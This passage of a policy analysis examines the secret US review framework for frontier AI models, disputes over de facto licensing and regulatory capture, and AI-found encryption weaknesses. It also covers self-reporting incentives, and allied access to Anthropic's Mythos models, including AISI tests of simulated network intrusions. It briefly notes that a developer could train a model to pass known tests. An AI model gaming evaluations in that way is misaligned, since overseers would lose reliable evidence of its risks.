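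The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. The order calls for classified tests but not a classified framework, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or it may contain some classified passages. The government has not explained this discrepancy, and by early November no court was known to have ruled on its reasons for withholding the framework.

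The messages to AI labs begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were clearing the first users of new models before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

It also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. To encourage companies to report threats, the act protects them from liability and protects what they share from disclosure. The public might have been able to obtain the same information more easily if the companies had never given it to the government under the act. For example, the act does not protect a customer list that a company mentions in a press release.

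### Licensing without a statute

The fullest argument that this amounts to licensing is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. It relies more on the order of events than on the text. Ten days after the president denied creating a licensing requirement, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 until the government approved a general release. The government thus influences what requirements a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although Congress has passed no law giving it that job.

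Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more burdensome than President Biden's policy. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says that the executive branch has taken on this role without any apparent statutory authorisation.

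A licensing system needs a standard, an official decision and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The framework provides for the first two. It is harder to tell whether there is a penalty, because the June order cited a way around Anthropic's safeguards, and there was not yet a framework for the company to refuse. But if the official who told Transformer that Anthropic had rejected a request to pause was right, developers have good reason to think that refusal is risky. The clearest test would be a company that launched a covered model without a review and faced no consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

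Under a voluntary scheme, a company that has "agreed" to wait has no official refusal to challenge in court. In that respect it is worse off than it would be under a licensing scheme. Daniel Bernstein could challenge the encryption rules in court because the State Department had told him that he needed a licence.

The Center for American Progress also gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse the scheme. A president could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, made a similar case in October in *The Many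 Open Questions*.

### The case for a voluntary and confidential review

The administration presents the order as developed "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to what it calls Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers the defense of government networks at length, which is also the order's main subject outside section 3. A voluntary scheme also has practical advantages. Officials produced this one in two months and can revise it as models change, while legislation would probably take much longer.

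The White House did not answer Semafor when it asked why the framework was private, so the case for secrecy must be drawn mostly from the order, the grounds given to Protect Democracy and common practice in security testing. That case is reasonable, but limited. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. Companies will also be more candid about a model's design and training data if their competitors cannot read the answers. A list of trusted partners would tell hackers which companies have powerful new models to steal.

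The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more neutral. Early access could help officials find dangerous uses before a release, but the scheme would leave gaps if developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short. Federal systems that held sensitive details about models would also become a target for attackers.

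None of these reasons justifies the government hiding everything. Knowing who marks a test, how long the marking takes or how to dispute the result does not help a developer cheat. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would keep the tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review. Export rules for computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed.

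In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations asked for the public release of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree on White House policy.

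The administration has published other promises by AI companies. On 29 September it released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord shows that a voluntary agreement with the same companies need not be secret, though it may well contain less that an adversary could use than the unpublished framework does.

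### What the secrecy gives to officials and to the largest labs

Because the framework's terms are unpublished and loosely defined, officials can decide that a model poses a national security risk after seeing it or learning who made it. They can also treat two similar models differently without anyone noticing, since each developer knows only how its own review went. The California judge who found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic could compare the Pentagon's conduct with a written law and with what the department had accepted before. A judge who suspected favouritism under the framework would first have to find out what its rules were.

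Companies that have read the framework know which models to submit, can time their launches, and may be able to tell customers that the government has reviewed a product. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this helps established firms, and the 28 organisations warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Smaller and open-source labs raised similar concerns with Nolan, and some feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Semafor heard that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it, which would be bad for safety as well as competition.

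However, the reported terms do not obviously favor the leading labs. The review covers their closed models but not open ones, so competitors that are trying to catch up face fewer obstacles. Limits on employees' access could also hurt a company that uses its newest model in its own research. Nvidia, which supports open models, took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive had met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If any company's lobbying shaped the framework's scope, it is at least as likely to have been Nvidia's as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

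The edits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly wrote in July would be much more informative. They may only have protected trade secrets, or they may have weakened the duties. Stigler's theory of regulation would lead us to expect weaker duties, but it is not evidence of what the companies wrote.

### Sacks's accusation in November

The most prominent charge of regulatory capture that autumn concerned a different set of rules, which were public. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders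 beg*. He had made much the same accusation against Anthropic before.

His suspicion has some basis. Evaluations and resident inspectors cost a large company relatively little, and capture theory predicts that established firms will favour rules that new ones cannot afford. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. A regulator ought at least to ask who gains when leading competitors agree that everyone should slow down.

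Amodei's defenders can fairly reply that the plan is aimed at frontier labs, so Anthropic would be among the first companies it burdened, and that a compulsory wait would give slower companies time to catch up. The proposal also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress had not adopted it. Critics could publicly challenge every part of it, including where a law should set its threshold, which would determine whether it favoured large companies.

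Because the US framework is unpublished, neither side can properly argue about regulatory capture in its case. Anthropic's published proposal drew an accusation of capture. Its edits to the framework drew much less attention, though only the edits are known to have reached officials who were writing rules at the time.

### The encryption findings

In the second case, the secret is a discovery rather than a rule. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Governments and companies have been slowly replacing it with post-quantum encryption, which relies on different problems that should be hard for even a future quantum computer to solve.

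In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now in use while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement published on 5 December that they had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). The public learned about the findings in pieces over a week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), written for Axios, reconstructs that week.

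| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Both companies find weaknesses and tell the US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers call impractical |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies, and eight technology companies support it |
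| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office deny any "immediate and widespread threat" in a separate statement |
| Following days | Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunge, and cybersecurity shares soar |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the weaknesses, and the White House and the director of national intelligence respond with statements of support |

On 2 December, the public heard both "immediately" and "no immediate threat" from the same agencies. The two official messages do not strictly contradict each other, because a danger can be urgent for people who need years to replace their systems without threatening anyone's bank account that week. But Caputo and colleagues found that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

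Anthropic's announcement of 30 November made matters worse. It described a possible attack on post-quantum encryption, and two days later the NSA told everyone to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. A reader who did not know about the private reports could easily have concluded that the government was recommending what AI had just broken. On 5 December the companies had to explain that the new weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. One sentence saying so on 2 December would probably have prevented much confusion.

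By Saturday a US official was assuring Axios that people did not "need to hoard food". Nobody can say how much of the fall in cryptocurrency prices the official warning caused, because rumours about AI and encryption had been circulating since the previous week.

### What the companies still withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms, described their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help others develop such attacks. The most reassuring detail of the week, if correct, came from a *Financial Times* report, relayed by the news site Bloomingbit, that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

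The case for withholding the methods is strong. The maker of a flawed program can usually write a patch, wait for people to install it and then publish the details. A weakness in an algorithm's underlying mathematics can't be patched, so every organisation that uses the algorithm has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own change to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods today could help attackers target any organisation that finishes later.

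But secrecy may not delay others for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could do the same, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". To defend their research, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument applies equally to keeping the findings secret. Others will also look harder now that everyone knows there are weaknesses to find.

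A partial warning mostly harms the people who must act on it. A bank or hospital with thousands of systems cannot tell which to replace first if it knows only that "some of the cryptography" is weak. Independent cryptographers cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Investors had to guess whether the fall in prices made sense. Anyone who knew the details could have judged that far better, although nothing published suggests that anybody traded on that knowledge.

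The NSA could also use a weakness that only it and two companies understand to read other countries' messages. This is an old suspicion, and Crypto AG and the RSA Security affair give people abroad grounds for it. However, the agency's behaviour suggests otherwise. If it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses, it would have kept quiet rather than urge a change that will make them useless. The United States also briefed Britain. The public cannot check how long the NSA knew before it spoke, because the companies are also keeping secret the date it found out.

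### Whether either case is capture

Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the public lost, whether the companies gained and whether the companies intended this result. The public has clearly lost something under the framework, since only a small group can see the terms on which officials review technology that may affect everyone. It is less certain that policy is worse, because a secret review may still allow officials to catch a dangerous model they would have missed with no review at all. The companies gained early knowledge of the rules and a chance to edit them, but they also face new burdens and a more powerful overseer. There is no public evidence that they asked for secrecy, and the official's remark about not broadcasting suggests that the government chose it.

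The charge is therefore unproven, and the framework looks more like a way for officials to gain influence over the companies than the reverse. That would be closer to co-optation, with leading developers giving officials an informal say over their launches in return for being allowed to stay in business. The June order gave developers a reason to accept, but outsiders cannot see what they got in return because the framework is secret.

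The encryption findings are a weaker case of capture. No regulator relaxed a rule, and both companies now face an expensive change to their systems. They did gain influence over the timing, since they described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". The White House promoted their statement, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, used the occasion to praise cooperation between the companies and the government. But the companies announced the consultation themselves, much as Lotus had announced its bargain with the NSA, and protecting users is a plausible reason for it. The main harm to the public was that it didn't get a clear first warning, which looks more like bad coordination than a plan.

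A few published facts would go a long way towards settling both questions:

- the framework without its classified tests, along with the draft that the three labs received and the edits they returned
- the date each model entered and left review, and any request to delay or restrict it
- the criteria for choosing trusted partners, even if the names stay secret
- the legal advice on the government's authority
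- the dates on which Anthropic and OpenAI reported the encryption weaknesses and on which officials first warned the operators of vulnerable systems

Some of this information can be published later. The dates of the encryption reports, for instance, might reveal which models made the discoveries, and could safely be released once most systems have changed over. An independent body, such as a congressional committee, could see them now. The labs' edits to the framework concern rules rather than vulnerabilities, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish their own suggestions without waiting for the court, unless they have promised the government not to.

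## Does self-reporting earn leniency? Theory and measured evidence

Too few cases of secretive software developers exist to show whether going to the government first makes officials more lenient. Pollution control and export licensing offer much more evidence, because companies in those fields have reported thousands of their own violations under published rules. Economists have also worked out when to expect a company to come forward.

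### When reporting pays

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published the best-known model of self-reporting in 1994. In a simple version, a company knows it has broken a rule. If it says nothing, the regulator catches it with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, so silence costs *pF* on average. If it reports, it pays a penalty *r* for certain. A company that cares only about average costs will report if *r* ≤ *pF*.

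A regulator that sets the penalty for self-reporting, *r*, just below the expected penalty for staying silent, *pF*, loses almost no deterrence, because breaking the rule still costs the company nearly as much as before. The regulator also saves the expense of investigating companies that report themselves. Risk-averse companies also benefit, because they pay a known penalty instead of risking a larger one.

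Suppose a software firm has sold a controlled product abroad without a licence. It puts its chance of being caught at 10 per cent and the penalty at $10 million, so staying silent costs it $1 million on average. It would report the sale if doing so cut the penalty to $600,000, but not if the penalty fell only to $5 million, half the full amount. If violations are hard to detect, only a very large discount will persuade companies to report them.

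The calculation changes when the firm can't be sure how officials will respond to its report.

| Penalty after a report | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Does the firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $600,000 | $600,000 | $1 million | Yes |
| Half the time nothing, half the time $1.2 million | $600,000 | $1 million | Yes |
| Nine times in ten $600,000, one time in ten the full $10 million | $1.54 million | $1 million | No |

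Unpredictability does no harm in the second case because the firm can bear even the worse outcome. In the third, a small risk of very harsh treatment outweighs a generous discount. With these numbers, the firm would keep quiet if it thought there was just over a 4 per cent chance that officials would ignore the discount. For a software developer, the worst response may be an order to withdraw its product, which can cost far more than a fine. An even smaller chance of such an order could keep the developer quiet if officials probably wouldn't have found out on their own.

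Kaplow and Shavell also assumed that companies already know about their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, stress that real companies have to look for them. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas plants for possible leaks. A company that looks may create evidence that regulators and plaintiffs can use against it. In the 1990s several firms, including the brewer Coors in Colorado, discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions. They told regulators, who might never have noticed, and received large fines. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to look. The same problem could arise in AI, where a developer often learns that a model is dangerous only by testing it.

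### When silence looks like bad news

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a regulator learns nothing about a particular company from its silence. But two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom suggest that silence can be very informative. Their argument, which economists call unraveling, was originally about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but it can also apply to a developer who knows how dangerous a product is.

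In a simple example, five developers have products with danger scores from 1 to 5. Officials know that each developer has measured its own score, but not what the score is. If nobody discloses, officials assume that each product has the average score, 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 look safer if they disclose, so they do. The remaining scores average 4, so the developer with a 3 discloses too. That leaves 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so the developer with a 4 also discloses. Officials can then infer that the only developer still silent has a score of 5.

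If this always happened, governments would hardly need disclosure rules. But the argument depends on conditions that often fail:

- Officials must know that the developer has the information. A developer that might not have run the test can stay silent without arousing much suspicion.
- They must be able to check what it discloses, since otherwise every developer would claim a score of 1.
- Disclosure must be cheap. A developer with a safe product may still keep quiet to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers.
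- Officials must draw the right conclusion. In laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information.
- Everyone must agree on what counts as bad news. A program's ability to break into networks may worry a regulator and attract an intelligence agency, so its maker may not know which way to shade the truth.

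Unraveling therefore applies only to some cases of visible secrecy. OpenAI openly withheld GPT-4's size in 2023, but it cited competition as well as safety, and it would have had the same commercial reason to withhold the size of a perfectly safe model. Officials had little reason to assume the worst, and their actions did not suggest that they did.

### What happened to polluters who came forward

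The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged self-reporting since 1995. Its penalties have one part that recovers what a company gained by breaking the rules and another that reflects the gravity of the offence. The EPA waives the gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60, and took steps to prevent it from happening again. If the company meets the other conditions but did not find the violation through systematic audits, the EPA reduces the gravity part by 75 per cent. The company still has to pay back what it gained, and it cannot use the policy for violations that caused serious harm.

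Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined what happened to facilities after they reported their own violations. Their sample was 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They matched each discloser with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed both groups for up to five years.

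| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |
| Accidental and other one-off toxic releases per year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |

So regulators did inspect self-reporting facilities less often, although the EPA had not promised to. They seem to have rewarded the right facilities, since the ones they inspected less also had fewer accidents. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that self-reporting facilities had also improved their compliance with the law. But self-reporting did not make up for a bad reputation. A former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to regard a self-report as a "red flag", and one inspector reasoned that a facility that makes one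 mistake is probably making others. Another inspector said she would be less suspicious of a facility that came forward.

The study is much better evidence than a pair of case histories, but companies chose whether to disclose. A new manager who takes pollution seriously might both report old violations and prevent new ones, and matching on past records cannot rule this out. The facilities also reported the release figures themselves. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on either inspections or compliance at factories in Michigan. It covers audits rather than disclosures, so both findings could be right.

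Most self-reported violations were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 self-reported cases, covering about 3,400 violations, with cases that the EPA had found by its usual methods between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations, against 17 per cent of the others. The telephone company GTE alone accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA also proposed smaller fines in self-reported cases, even before any discount.

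This fits the EPA's refusal to reduce penalties for serious harm, and suggests that companies may confess to small offences to earn goodwill while keeping quiet about large ones. A regulator that judges its policy by the number of confessions could think it was working much better than it was. Jodi Short's later research on Clean Air Act facilities suggests a remedy. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports her finding that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them rather than merely warning them.

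### Reporting an export violation

The Commerce Department's policy on export violations applies more directly to software, because it covers companies that send controlled code or technology abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) revised the penalties. The legal maximum for each violation was then the greater of $364,992 or twice the value of the transaction. Unless a case is egregious, officials start from a lower figure and adjust it for aggravating and mitigating facts. The table shows the highest starting penalty for an illegal sale worth $100 million.

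| | Company reports the sale | Company does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Since September 2024 | $50 million | $100 million |

Self-reporting still halves the penalty, but the reduction can now be worth up to $50 million instead of $125,000. The bureau also now formally treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. It aims to resolve minor cases within 60 days with a warning letter or no action.

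By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, halving the penalty for self-reporting should persuade only companies that expect at least an even chance of being caught. If officials imposed the legal maximum for deliberate silence, that threshold would fall to one in four. In practice, companies that report themselves have fared much better than the starting penalties suggest. The law firm Winston & Strawn cites earlier BIS guidance that fewer than 3 per cent of disclosures had led to a civil penalty. At that rate, reporting would be worthwhile even for a company with only a 1.5 per cent chance of being caught, assuming that the few penalised reporters paid half the value of the sale and that those caught paid all of it. But the 3 per cent figure mixes serious violations with clerical errors, so a company that had armed a hostile state could hardly rely on it.

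Two recent cases also suggest that self-reporting earns leniency, though the companies' conduct was very different. The chip maker GlobalFoundries reported 74 shipments, worth about $17 million, that it had sent to a blacklisted company after a data-entry error. Its penalty, in November 2024, was $500,000, or 3 per cent of the shipments' value. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, did not report its violations and agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods.

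It is less clear whether the policy brings in more reports. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* records an 80 per cent rise in disclosures of serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year. But the United States had recently imposed broad new controls on Russia and on advanced chips for China, so companies also had more rules they could violate. WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy* reports that, as of April 2023, BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since it began handling minor cases faster in June 2022.

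The Justice Department, which prosecutes deliberate violations, adopted its own policy in March 2026. It generally declines to prosecute a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* explains that under the previous rules for national security cases, the company could expect a non-prosecution agreement, a less favourable result. In June, the German manufacturer Bosch became the first company to benefit from the new policy, in a case over exports to the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei. It still paid $36 million to settle the allegations, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

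Extreme Networks, an American company, sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer. It investigated and cooperated, but told the Justice Department only when press coverage was imminent. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that the company missed the more favourable outcome because it disclosed late. In October it signed a non-prosecution agreement and paid about $976,000. A company that waits to see whether journalists will find out may therefore lose much of the credit for reporting.

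Officials' behaviour may also be getting harder to predict. BIS penalised the engineering company Exyte even though it had reported itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke said the case confirmed that disclosure may not prevent a penalty where Russia, semiconductors or blacklisted companies are involved. It warned that more such penalties could lead firms to handle violations internally. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Higher fines make it riskier to stay silent, but they encourage companies to report violations only if they still expect leniency for doing so.

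### Whether people overrate secret information

Reporting in confidence also affects how officials judge what a developer tells them. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) describes three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they judged documents presented as secret to be of higher quality.

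The researchers explained the work in the New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*. One experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. People rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret, and thought decisions based on it were wiser.

If officials react in the same way, they may give too much weight to what a developer tells them in private. A confidential warning that a program can break into banks could alarm them more than a published one, and a confidential assurance about the program's safeguards could calm them more. The bias could help or harm the developer. Officials can guard against this bias by testing the product themselves and comparing it with products that anyone can buy.

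The experiments are only indirect evidence about software. A secret label on a government paper means that an official thought the contents worth protecting, and such information is sometimes better, whereas a company can mark anything "confidential". Officials who read classified papers every day may also be less impressed by the label than the participants were.

People can value a secret document without approving of secrecy. In a survey experiment, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments. They tolerated secrecy more when it protected sensitive information and less when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. By analogy, the public might accept a developer's silence about how an attack works much more readily than silence about its agreements with officials.

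### How far this applies to a new AI capability

The export policy applies directly to some of what AI companies do. A developer that lets a foreign engineer see controlled source code without a licence has committed a recognised offence, and can look up roughly what penalty to expect if it reports itself.

A discovery that a new model can find security holes is different, because having that ability usually breaks no law and so there is no penalty to reduce. There is often no rule on what officials may do next either. Like the firm in the last row of the first table, the developer has to guess whether they will thank it, ask it to wait or order it to shut the product down. In 2026, the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently after both had briefed it.

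The programmes that granted leniency also excluded or penalised the most serious cases. The EPA will not waive penalties for violations that cause serious harm, and BIS has fined companies that self-reported sales that raised major security concerns. An AI finding is worth reporting mainly because it could be serious, so the evidence that self-reporting earns leniency is weakest for the reports governments most need.

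The chance of discovery probably carries over better. Once a model is on sale, customers, competitors and academic researchers look for ways around its safeguards, so a developer that finds a serious gap should expect someone else to find it soon. Kaplow and Shavell's *p* is then close to 1, and the developer benefits from reporting as long as officials treat it no worse than if they had heard from someone else. For an unreleased model that only a few employees have used, *p* may be close to zero. Developers therefore have the least incentive to report on models still inside their own laboratories, unless they expect a leak or plan a release soon.

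A regulator's past dealings with a company also affect leniency. EPA inspectors could compare a confession with years of inspection records, and they were more lenient towards facilities with clean ones. Governments have only a short history with most AI developers, and can use it to judge them only if officials track which warnings proved accurate. Developers may also get less credit for volunteering information as more states make AI incident reports compulsory. The EPA, for example, gives no penalty discount for a violation that a company found through monitoring the law already required.

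## Which government to tell: allies, rivals and conflicting duties

When a home government is lenient with a developer, that does not help other countries. They run much of the same software and face the same hackers, but they learn of a danger only if the developer or its home government tells them. Anthropic briefed US officials on its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, while most other governments had to rely on what the company published.

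### Who could examine Mythos

Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They had expected to discuss the Middle East and government debt, but Mythos dominated their talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the BBC that Mythos deserved every finance minister's attention. The American Bazaar quotes him comparing it with the Strait of Hormuz, then at the centre of a conflict with Iran. He said everyone knew where the strait was and how large, whereas Mythos was an "unknown, unknown".

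Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, suggested that Anthropic might have managed to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). His bank responded more calmly, putting Mythos on the agenda of a resilience group's next scheduled meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* instead described an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks. The group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

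Few foreign officials could test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office had also held talks without getting access, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, although OpenAI had given the Commission access to one of its new models.

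| Foreign body | Access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | Tested Mythos Preview in April, but reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its September launch |
| British banks | Anthropic planned in mid-April to give them access the following week |
| BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency | In talks in April, but could not test the model |
| AI Office, European Commission | Talks in the spring, but no access |
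| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offered access at the end of May, began testing Mythos 5 in September |

Governments without access could not easily tell a real danger from good marketing. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier calling the launch "very much a PR play". Gizmodo reports that the Dutch cybersecurity agency told Politico it was hard to verify the impact of the flaws without technical details.

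The AISI had access to Mythos and filled part of this gap by publishing its results within a week, which helped many other governments that had no access. The institute found Mythos roughly as good as competing models at single hacking tasks but better at combining steps into a complete intrusion. In three of ten attempts, the model finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

### The June order abroad

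At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released a newer version that the agency did not have.

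Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries as well as foreign employees of US companies. On 26 June the department let some organisations, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again. The order had also made no exception for the AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

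*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation. Buying access through a large cloud platform did not help, because Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the platforms too.

The two researchers, from the University of Surrey, argue that such orders push other states to seek alternatives, writing that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it". Their main precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Europe did this despite its alliance with the United States, because no American promise could fully remove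 the risk. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most states can build their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models and produced all of the 50 top-ranked models. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access, share computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models on domestic machines as a fallback. Those machines would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while frontier training costs billions.

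The order plausibly encouraged states to prepare fallbacks, but it is much less clear that it made them build anything. Britain began the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April, two months before the order. Galileo is also an imperfect comparison, because a satellite system can serve for years, while a state that wants to stay at the AI frontier must keep training more expensive models.

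An American order could also push allies towards China, whose companies make the leading open-weight models. In a joint British and American test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap is material, but Washington cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model that a foreign agency already runs on its own computers.

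### When the home government objects

A developer's own government may object to it showing its work to an ally. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until US officials had reviewed them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model and that these were American companies. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

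Earlier that month, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AISI, although comparable American organisations got it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company did not explain why, so it is unclear whether officials had asked it to bypass the institute. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and said the AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain could not seriously count on the AISI having access for more than another two years.

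The administration dropped its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He said he was very confident that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Britain had regained its access through diplomacy and had no legal right to keep it.

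### How Britain learned of the encryption weaknesses

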